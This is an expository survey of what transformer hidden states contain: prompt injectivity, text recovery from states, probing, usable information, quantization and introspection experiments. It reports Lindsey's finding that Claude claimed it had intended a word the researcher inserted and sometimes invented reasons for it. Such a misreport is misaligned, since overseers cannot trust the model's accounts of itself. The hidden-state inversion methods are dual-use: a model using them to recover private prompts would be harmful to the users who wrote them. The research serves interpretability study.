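A language model first divides its input, the prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use in experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds another list that encodes the token's position. Twelve layers then update these lists in turn. In each layer, a step called attention adds to each position's list a weighted mixture of numbers from that position and earlier ones, and a small network transforms the result. A network built this way is called a transformer, and the list at each position after each layer is called a hidden state.

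The model uses only the final state at the last position to choose the next token. It computes 50,257 weighted sums of that state's 768 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. It converts these sums, called logits, to probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

Nearly all the information loss happens when the model picks the token. The final state consists of 768 numbers of 32 bits each, so it can hold up to 24,576 bits. The logits are 50,257 weighted sums of those numbers, and ordinarily they lose none of this information because one can solve for the original numbers. But one token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that earlier research shows hidden states contain information well beyond the model's prediction of the next token.

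### Why different prompts produce different states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, the standard type of transformer that generates text produces different final states at the last token for any two different prompts. The mapping from prompts to these states is therefore injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output, so it loses no information about the prompt. This holds even though some steps in a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. Normalisation, for example, rescales a vector to a standard size, so it gives the same output for a vector and its double. Many researchers had assumed that such steps make a model discard some of its input.

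The proof treats the distance between the states of two fixed prompts as a function of the model's weights. A transformer combines additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar operations, so this function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, if a model had a single weight w and the two states differed by w² − w, they would coincide only at w = 0 and w = 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 1. A function with a sharp corner could instead be zero for every negative w, so a random weight could easily make the two states coincide.

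Nikolaou and colleagues can rule out a distance of zero for every choice of weights by finding one choice that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the researchers switch off everything except the initial embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, the researchers choose weights that put almost all the attention on the first difference. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the chance that any two have the same hidden state is also zero.

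The result still holds after any finite number of training steps, even though training changes the weights and could in principle push them towards a collision. Each step is a real-analytic function of the weights. Except at points that have probability zero, it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot flatten it into a set with no volume.

### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no pair closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In the final layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

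Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. Each state depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it, so the algorithm can work from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

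Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a different search on the same model. For each position, they adjusted a list of numbers until it reproduced the observed state, then looked for the nearest real token. This recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%. They emphasise the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps probably helped too, since these alone brought the rate to about 84% in another test. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts in their comparison of the methods and was at least 27 times faster.

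Most of the failures involved common short words, whose lists of numbers lie close to those of many other tokens. The states still contained the information. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran a wrongly recovered text through the model, the resulting states were about ten orders of magnitude further from the original states than a correct text's were, so an attacker could recognise a failed attempt without knowing the original text.

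### Limits of the theorem

The theorem applies to models whose weights start from random values. Someone building a model by hand can easily create an exception by giving two tokens the same initial list of numbers, so that swapping them never changes any state.

A more serious limit is that the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. The final state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt can carry about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must share a state. Nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish, so collisions between real texts could still be extremely rare.

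von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured the effect of coarser rounding on models from the Llama and Qwen families. Rounding the internal numbers to 8 bits produced no collisions among the sampled prompts, but rounding them to 4 bits produced a few, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the weights did less harm. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT still recovered every token in the two it tested. A model with rounded weights can still compute its states with finer numbers, so different prompts can still give different results.

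### Why some layers are easier to read

If the states in every layer identify the prompt, every layer holds the same information about the prompt and about anything that affects the states only through it, such as its topic or the grammatical role of a word. The data processing inequality then holds with equality from the first layer to the last.

Yet researchers find some layers much easier to read than others. They usually read a layer with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some property from the hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state and converts it to a probability. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers often assume that the middle layers are best, and probes for places and dates improve through the early layers before levelling off around the middle. Researchers commonly train a separate probe on every layer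 to find the best one for a given property. The inequality cannot explain the differences between layers, because the amount of information does not change.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the same reasoning to BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once. They assumed that no two of BERT's states are identical, which the later theorem does not prove for BERT's design. Let X be a grammatical property, S the sentence and Y its states. The states are computed from the sentence, so I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;S). One can also recover the sentence from the states, so I(X;S) ≤ I(X;Y), and the two are equal. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information the sentence contains about its grammar and show nothing about BERT.

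The argument also challenges the usual preference for simple probes. A probe's average error, measured in bits, gives a lower bound on the information in the state, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. A researcher who wants to measure mutual information should therefore use the most powerful probe available. Those who prefer simple probes must want to measure something else, which Pimentel and colleagues call ease of extraction.

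Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far a trained probe can fall short of a perfect one. In eleven languages, they compared probes trained on BERT's states with probes trained on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of its sentence. In principle, BERT's states include everything fastText has, since they identify the word. For parts of speech in English, the BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Turkish the order was reversed, with 0.36 bits for BERT and 0.23 for fastText. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. The reversals do not violate the inequality, because the experiments measured what the probes had learned from limited data.

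### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. They specify a reader by listing the prediction methods it can use, such as all linear probes, and call this set V. Let H_V(X|Y) be the lowest average uncertainty about the target X that any method in V can achieve after seeing the state Y, and let H_V(X) be the lowest it can achieve without seeing Y. The usable information is

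I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the target is whether the earlier state, with its four equally likely values, is either 1 or 4. The state determines the answer, so it carries 1 bit of information about the answer. But as the value goes from 1 to 4, a linear probe's prediction can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, and here the answer is yes at both ends and no in the middle. The probe's best prediction is 50% for every value, so the usable information is zero. If a device first replaces the value with its distance from 2.5, the result is 1.5 when the answer is yes and 0.5 when it is no, and a linear probe can extract the full bit.

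Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to make the same point. In RSA, the encryption key can be public, and someone with unlimited computing power could use it to work out how to decrypt a message. The encrypted text and the plain text therefore carry equal mutual information about, for example, an enemy's plans. But someone without that computing power can extract almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text, so decryption increases the usable information. Usable information also depends on direction, since encrypting a known message is much easier than decrypting an unknown one.

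Usable information can also change for one reader and not for another. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured it in more than six million Etsy product listings. After the release of ChatGPT, the information in a listing that a language model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product rose by 0.143 bits. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

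### Whether usable information refutes the inequality

Processing can increase usable information, and in that sense Xu and colleagues are right that their measure violates the data processing inequality. They even describe it as invalidating the inequality, but the theorem concerns mutual information, which did not increase in either example. Taking the distance from 2.5 kept the 1 bit about the target and made it easier to read, but reduced the information about the exact value from 2 bits to 1.

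A version of the inequality also holds for usable information. If the reader could do the processing itself and then apply any of its usual methods, having someone else do the processing first cannot increase usable information. Usable information can rise only when the processing is beyond the reader's abilities, as decryption is for someone without the computing power, so the increase measures work that the reader no longer has to do.

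A blog post by lydianottingham defends the inequality differently, by arguing that information enters through the choice of processing. Someone has to find the right function, and a language model's function comes from training on a huge amount of text. The argument is good when the processing draws on something related to the target. In one of the post's supposed counterexamples, the processing subtracts a distribution's true average, which the observer does not know, from each data point. The output then depends on more than the data, so the theorem's assumption of a Markov chain can fail. The argument is weaker against the RSA example, where the public key already determines how to decrypt the message and only the computation is missing.

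Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a newer version of the challenge in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and it too can increase through computation alone. Conway's Game of Life, for example, has a few simple rules for switching squares on a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only those rules to predict every later pattern. A limited observer benefits from also learning about the shapes that emerge and travel across the grid, so it can learn more from the data than the rules that generated them. Finzi and colleagues call the conflict with classical theory a seeming paradox and resolve it by limiting the observer.

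### Why processing helps a classifier trained on limited data

A reader with enough computing power can still lack data. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) ask why engineers clean up images before classifying them, even though cleaning adds no information about what the images show. They prove that processing can never make an ideal classifier, which knows the exact probabilities, more accurate. They then study a classifier that must learn from examples.

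In their model, each item is a list of d numbers from one of two equally common classes. The classes have the same normally distributed noise and differ only in their averages. The classifier estimates each class's average from labelled examples and assigns a new item to the class with the nearer average. With unlimited examples, it becomes the ideal classifier. The processing reduces the list to fewer numbers while keeping the full difference between the class averages.

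Suppose the lists have 2,000 numbers, the processing reduces them to 1,000, and the true averages are three standard deviations apart. Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives these error rates:

| Labelled examples per class | Errors with the full list | Errors with the reduced list |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 500 | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The processing removes numbers that carry no information about the class. Without it, the classifier estimates an average in every direction, and the small errors in the useless directions add up. Removing half of the directions removes about half of this error. The formula is an approximation that works best for long lists of numbers. When each class has the same number of examples, it predicts that the processing helps for any finite number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer also show that a computer can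 learn the right reduction from unlabelled examples.

The same pattern appeared with real images. Removing artificial noise before classification reduced errors, and the relative improvement rose and then fell as the number of labelled images grew. The noise remover had learned from 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw, which could explain part of its benefit, but a version trained without clean images gave similar results. Researchers who train probes on hidden states also have limited labelled data, so a layer can be easier to read because a probe needs fewer examples to learn from it, even if every layer contains the same information.

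### What a successful probe does not show

Because a state identifies the prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could compute from the state anything that can be computed from the prompt. Concluding from the probe's success that the model did any of this computation is a mistake that Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call the readout fallacy. Earlier researchers had trained networks to combine two uncertain cues and concluded that the networks represented probabilities, because a second network could use their states to combine the cues with a third cue. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a network that copied its inputs would have passed the same test.

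Kalburge and Lengyel propose a stricter test, in which the state must contain the probabilities and must also have discarded irrelevant details of the input. The networks they examined failed it. An injective language model also fails, because it discards nothing. They also describe a weaker standard, under which the state may keep other details as long as a linear probe can isolate the probabilities. A language model could meet this weaker standard, which gives researchers a reason to use simple probes despite the argument for powerful ones.

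A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that may be detecting individual words instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy could mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak. If the prompt determines the answer and the hidden state identifies the prompt, the information must be present, so the probe is too weak.

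A model may not use a property even when a simple probe can find it in the model's hidden states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had to report a value from its prompt and gave the wrong one. A linear probe on the final-layer state, from which the model computed its answer, found the correct value in 74% of these trials, while guessing would have succeeded in 2%.

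Researchers test what a model uses by changing a state and checking whether the output changes. One method, patching, copies a state from one run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied patching and probes to image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the states at the objects' positions, but replacing those states no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. A probe is therefore a readout of the state, but not necessarily of what the model will do. A model's answers to questions about its own states are a different kind of readout.

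### Keeping only the signs

A hidden state is a long list of graded numbers, so one can also binarise the state itself by keeping one bit per number. The bits from two vectors still give a good estimate of the angle between them. A random direction divides the space into a positive and a negative side, and each vector's bit records which side it is on. The two bits differ only if the boundary passes between the vectors, which happens with probability 60/180, or one third, for vectors 60 degrees apart. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) traces this method to a 2002 paper by Moses Charikar.

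With 1,024 random directions, about 341 of the signs should differ. The count has a standard deviation of about 15, so multiplying the observed share by 180 degrees gives the angle to within about 3 degrees. Each vector takes 1,024 bits, compared with 32,768 for 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each. The vector's length is lost, as in one-bit compressed sensing without dither. *BitNet Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a system that stores the signs together with the size of the largest number in each vector, which restores an overall scale.

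Search engines use this kind of compression for text embeddings. These are vectors that a neural network computes from texts, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The vectors' lengths usually do not matter for search, but small differences in angle do, because the engine has to rank texts that are all close to the query. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) gives an example where the embeddings of a query and a relevant text have the same signs. The engine then cannot use the signs to measure how close the text is to the query, or to rank it against other texts with the same signs.

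Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, measured how often compression changes such rankings. For each of 160 queries, they compared the nearest vector with each of the next 31. They counted an error whenever compression made the nearest vector tie with the other one or rank behind it. They also tested rotating the vectors before compression. Rotation mixes the numbers in each vector without changing any lengths or angles.

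| Vectors | One bit per number | One bit, rotated first | Two bits per number | Two bits, rotated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere text embeddings | 8.9% | 15.6% | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| GIST image descriptions | 100% | 14.8% | 35.8% | 9.3% |

The 100% error rate is probably due to ties. GIST descriptions record the strength of edges and textures in an image, which is never negative, so the signs would all be the same and every comparison would be a tie. Rotation produces a mixture of positive and negative numbers, which makes the signs useful. Rotation adds no information, but as with the reordered four-value state, it changes which information is kept after thresholding.

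For the text embeddings, rotation made the rankings worse but improved the two-bit codes' estimates of distances in general, raising the correlation between the true and estimated order of distances from 0.75 to 0.91. With two-bit codes, almost half of the comparisons with the narrowest margins came out differently after compression, while none of the 309 with the widest margins did.

### Features that are only on or off

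Researchers also binarise hidden states to make them easier to understand. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, each with its own strength. Ideally a feature corresponds to one concept, such as computer code, but many features make sense only when they are strong and respond to a mix of unrelated text when they are weak.

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to make features easier to interpret by allowing each one to be only on or off. This loses information even when a feature's meaning is already clear. If the feature's strength when active is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the best single replacement is 1, and the average squared error is a quarter of the average squared strength. In the paper's experiments, on-or-off features reproduced the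 model's internal activations less accurately than graded ones, and the model predicted the next token less well when it ran on these reproductions.

The on-or-off features seemed easier to understand than graded ones at first. The researchers had one language model write a description of each feature and then use it to predict where the feature would be active. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, these predictions scored 0.88 out of 1 for on-or-off features and 0.78 for graded ones, based on a single training run. In a smaller model, the advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers counted features more heavily the more often they were active. The most common on-or-off feature in that model was active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no graded feature was active on more than a tenth.

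Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in low strengths had moved into these very common features. They call the result negative and do not recommend on-or-off features for most purposes. However, the features did well on the narrower task of detecting whether a text contained a particular concept. After further training of both kinds, the on-or-off features scored higher than the graded ones in three of the four layers tested, with 67.8 against 60.4 in one middle layer.

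Some features have more than two meaningful levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaced graded values with two levels throughout some small models and found that certain features did not fit. One of them, in a model that matches brackets, had different values for text outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Two levels would merge at least two of these three cases. Other features rose continuously through a text, which helped the model attend more to recent tokens. An on-or-off version could mark only one point in that rise.

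## Language models asked about their own internal states

Researchers can train a probe on a model's hidden states, or they can ask the model about them. When they ask the model, the state is inside the network, the readout is a word or a digit, and the target is some feature of the state. One advantage over asking people is that researchers can put a known feature into the state beforehand and check the answer against it.

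### Injecting a concept before asking

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, asked an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights and 64 layers whether someone had altered its internal activity. To represent a concept such as cats, they compared the model's hidden states on prompts about cats with its hidden states on neutral prompts and took the main direction in which the two sets differed. Adding this direction to the hidden states while the model writes makes it talk about cats.

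The researchers added the direction only in layers 21 to 42, and only while the model processed the opening messages of a conversation. They then stopped adding it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from the states the model had stored for the opening messages.

Across nine concepts, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found this small difference by reading the graded probability directly from the logits for the next word instead of collecting answers. Detecting it from sampled answers alone would take about 39,000 answers from each condition for an 80% chance of success. The same problem occurs with a steady voltage far from a threshold, where nearly all the signs are identical.

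The answers changed when the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier internal states. The document also quoted the abstract of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that found that Claude models have some ability to do this. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

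The document made the model better at distinguishing trials with an injection from those without one, not just more likely to say yes overall. Its d′, a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, rose from about 0.13 to 2.15. At the original d′, a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would correspond to a hit rate of only about 1%. If half the trials contain an injection, one sampled answer with the document gives about 0.21 bits of information about whether there was an injection, compared with less than 0.0001 bits without the document.

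Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, and the wording had large and sometimes puzzling effects. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 50% for the plain question and 84% for the best prompt. The best prompt began with several paragraphs of meaningless filler text, then asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". A model could answer correctly because the concept was influencing it, without detecting that anyone had injected anything. Telling the model falsely that the researchers had retrained its weights gave similar results to describing the injection correctly, so the model apparently could not identify what they had done.

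The explanatory document had the opposite effect on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, lowering its accuracy from 75% to 38%. With the document, the model answered yes 97% of the time when there was no injection, but only about 73% of the time when there was one, a rate inferred from the accuracy figure. Its answers still carried about 0.09 bits of information, but only for someone who knew that a "yes" made an injection less likely.

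### How many bits identify the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They showed it a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and asked for a number. They excluded the probability of "no injection" and calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. Nine equally likely concepts have an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

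| Prompt | Bits about which concept | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.61 | 19% |
| Plain question with the explanatory document | 1.05 | 33% |
| Best of the 24 prompts | 1.66 | 52% |

The best prompt was a question, in poetic language, about whether anything was "echoing", and it came with a text about the history of introspection in human psychology. Since it was the best of 24 prompts, chance probably contributed to its score.

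The 1.05 bits came mostly from a few concepts. The model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when it was the injected concept and "truth" 95.6% of the time when it was, but it also often chose them when they were wrong. It chose "bread" only 0.2% of the time when that was correct. On average, it gave the correct concept a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

The researchers read the choices from layer 62, before the network had finished, and excluded the option of denying an injection, so these figures do not describe the answers a user would see. The figures are also a lower bound on the information in the hidden states. Someone who could compare the altered states in layer 42 with unaltered ones could identify the added direction exactly and so recover all 3.17 bits.

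### Why the reading improves with depth

The researchers read intermediate layers with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from partway through the network to word probabilities using the weights that the model normally applies only at the end. The injection stopped at layer 42, but the logit lens showed no effect on the answer until about layer 48. The gap between trials with and without an injection was widest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

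The rise is compatible with the data processing inequality, even though the model computes later layers from earlier ones, because the logit lens measures usable information. Usable information can increase if later layers convert the answer into a form that the final weights can decode.

The mutual information at the last position can also increase, because attention brings in information from earlier positions at every layer. Suppose the first position of a text holds 1 bit about an injection and the last position holds none. If the next layer copies that bit to the last position, each position holds 1 bit, but the two together still hold only 1.

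In the experiment, the injected concept (X) affected the stored states of the opening messages (Y), which affected the state where the model answers (Z). The inequality guarantees that Z contains no more information about X than Y does, whichever layer Z comes from. It does not require Z to contain less of that information at layer 60 than at layer 45.

The fall at the end means that the injection has less effect on the choice between "yes" and "no", because at the last layer the logit lens is the model's normal output step. Anyone who sees only the answer therefore loses information, though the final state may still contain it in a form that barely affects those two words.

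Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not know why the signal fades. Training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or such claims may have been rare in the text it learned from. They cite Macar and colleagues, who traced detection in a Gemma model to features that suppress a default "no". Disabling that model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%.

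### A shift towards "yes" on every question

An injection can also make a model answer yes to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues added concepts to the hidden states of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its apparent accuracy reached 97.3%.

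They then injected the same concepts but asked factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The apparent detection was therefore a general bias towards "yes".

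The 97.3% was also not the rate at which the model said "yes", because it was corrected for the model's preference for "no". Without an injection, the logit of "yes" was 3.96 below that of "no". A rise of 3.19 still leaves it 0.77 below, which corresponds to a roughly 32% probability of "yes". With this correction, a model that usually answers "no" can seem to detect almost everything.

Yet the same model did well on questions where a bias towards "yes" could not help. Hahami and colleagues injected one concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. The model's accuracy was up to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one, accuracy was up to 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. At 88% accuracy, if the errors were spread evenly over the other nine sentences,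 the answers carried about 2.4 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the sentence, while a yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit.

The model succeeded only when the injection was in an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance beyond about layer 10. In a version with five sentences, every attention unit in the layer after the injection responded most to the altered sentence. The logit lens gave the correct sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. These results fit the explanation that attention carries the information to the last position and later layers turn it into an answer.

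These results show that the model's answers can depend on the location and strength of an injection into its states, but not that the model recognised an alteration. An injection may make a sentence stand out, so that the model would choose it in answer to almost any "Which sentence…?" question. The factual questions tested for a bias towards "yes", but Hahami and colleagues report no similar test for a bias towards the altered sentence.

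### Lindsey's evidence for limited introspection

Lindsey used a similar control in larger models and got a different result. In Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, injecting concepts did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked about injected thoughts, the model reported detecting a thought and correctly identified the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Trials counted only if the model reported the detection before mentioning the concept.

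Adding a concept to the hidden states makes a model more likely to mention it. A model could name the concept for that reason alone, or notice its own odd choice of words and infer that something was wrong. Reporting the detection before naming the concept excludes these explanations. Lindsey also tested whether the injection made the model say yes because that would give it a chance to talk about the concept. When the prompt also invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, the success rate was almost unchanged, at 18% in 50 trials.

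In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported detecting one, so its true false-positive rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. A "yes" was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" did little to rule one out. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model answers "no" in 80% of those, a "no" still leaves a 44% chance that there was one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model uses its earlier states when it isn't asked about injections. Lindsey asked Claude to say a word that a sentence brought to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the states for the earlier sentence, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a random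 concept did not have this effect, nor did injecting bread after the word had appeared.

The model's claim that it intended the word therefore depended on its states from before the word appeared. But the claim was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word, and the model sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. This shows that a readout can be inaccurate even when it depends on the relevant state.

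Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspection only if it meets four conditions. The description must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through the model's earlier output. The model must also have registered the fact about its state before reporting it, rather than converting the state directly into words. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for this last condition, calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", and warns that descriptions of how an injection feels may be made up.

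### Unusual text mistaken for an altered state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a correct "yes" in such experiments may show only that the model detected something unusual. In Lindsey's test, the model's states were unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model that detected only the unusualness would score the same as one that detected the injection. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept.

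Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only answers allowed were an injection or nothing. But they also reported injections on many of the trials where only the text was strange. When Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds apart. Llama's answers were close to chance, with a bias toward reporting an injection, and Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

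The experiment does not show that Claude would fail, since outsiders could not alter the hidden states of the model Lindsey used. Lindsey had also found that Claude models could name an injected concept while copying the sentence they were reading, so the injection did not simply replace the text. But that task did not require them to say whether an unusual influence came from the text or from inside the network. Random directions injected at a higher strength also made Claude Opus 4.1 report a thought on 9 of 100 trials, as one would expect if it was partly responding to anything unusual.

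*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also argues that models can detect an anomaly without identifying the concept behind it, although it accepts that Lindsey demonstrated access to internal states. The bits that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured are evidence that some models carry information about the concept. However, the researchers accept that the injected direction may persist in the states and influence which number the model chooses, without the model recognising it as an injection.

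Even a model that could always tell injections from strange text might not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could report an alteration whenever the length of a hidden state exceeded a threshold. This rule could be very accurate and would depend on the state, but like a thermostat, it would not be introspective. They conclude that researchers need evidence about how the network produces its answer as well as how often the answer is right.

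### Ratings from 0 to 9

A rating allows a finer answer than yes or no. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied ratings of four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion weights. After every turn they asked, for example, "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They then removed the question so that it could not affect later turns. For comparison, they trained probes to read the same four affective states from the models' hidden states.

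Each rating was recorded in three ways: as the most likely digit, as a digit sampled at random according to the model's probabilities (as in ordinary use), and as the average of all ten digits weighted by probability. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40% on one occasion, and 90% and 10% on another. The most likely digit is 5 both times, but the weighted averages are 5.4 and 5.1.

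The most likely digit varied little. Its entropy was between 0.53 and 1.06 bits for the four states, out of a possible 3.32. After Martorell and Bianchi sorted the weighted averages into ten bins for a fair comparison, their entropy was between 0.85 and 1.54 bits. The averages also correlated more strongly with the probe, here measured just after the question:

| State | Most likely digit | Sampled digit | Weighted average |
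|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Interest | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Focus | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Higher entropy alone would not have made the average a better readout. The sampled digits had about as much entropy as the averages, and slightly more for impulsivity, but some of that entropy came from the random draw and carried no information about the state. All three readings come from the same ten probabilities, so by the data processing inequality none can carry more information about the state than those probabilities. A user who sees one digit could approximate the weighted average only by asking the same question many times from the same point in the conversation and averaging the answers.

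### How the question changes the state

Martorell and Bianchi measured the question's effect by comparing the probe's reading at the start of the answer with its reading at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as much, so the shift did not depend on asking about feelings.

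The affective question not only shifted the readings but also disrupted their order. If every reading had moved by the same amount, the shift could be subtracted without losing information. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between an ordinary reply and the answer to the affective question was only 0.12. By the time the model gave its rating, the probe's reading had lost most of what distinguished one moment of a conversation from another.

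The ratings followed the new state better than the old one. Martorell and Bianchi included only combinations of model and affective state where the rating and the probe had a positive, statistically significant association. In these, the probe reading from before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, and the reading from after it explained 13.6%. If the variables were normally distributed, these shares would correspond to about 0.015 and 0.105 bits. Only 13 of the 32 combinations qualified before the question and 19 after it, so the typical relationship across all combinations was weaker than these figures.

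During the conversations, the ratings and the probe readings often moved in opposite directions. Average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose between the first turn and the tenth, while the probe readings for the same states fell. Larger models were no better at tracking the state they were in before the question.

Reporting an internal state causes a different disturbance in a language model than reporting an emotion does in a person. The model's hidden states for earlier text stay in memory unchanged, and the question adds new states after them. The model could in principle use attention to read the earlier states, as it must have done when it detected a concept injected into an earlier message. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it did so when rating its feelings. Researchers can avoid the disturbance by reading the earlier states directly, but not if they have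 only the model's answer.

### Inference mistaken for introspection

A model's answer can match its hidden state without reporting that state. Suppose a user describes the death of a friend, the reading from a wellbeing probe falls, and the model rates its own happiness as 2. The rating could be based on the sad conversation, without using the state that the probe reads. The rating and the state would then agree because both depend on the same text.

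*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to showing people a thermometer reading taken while they slept and asking whether they have a fever. They can answer correctly, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer. Philosophers call the special way people know their own mental states "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour.

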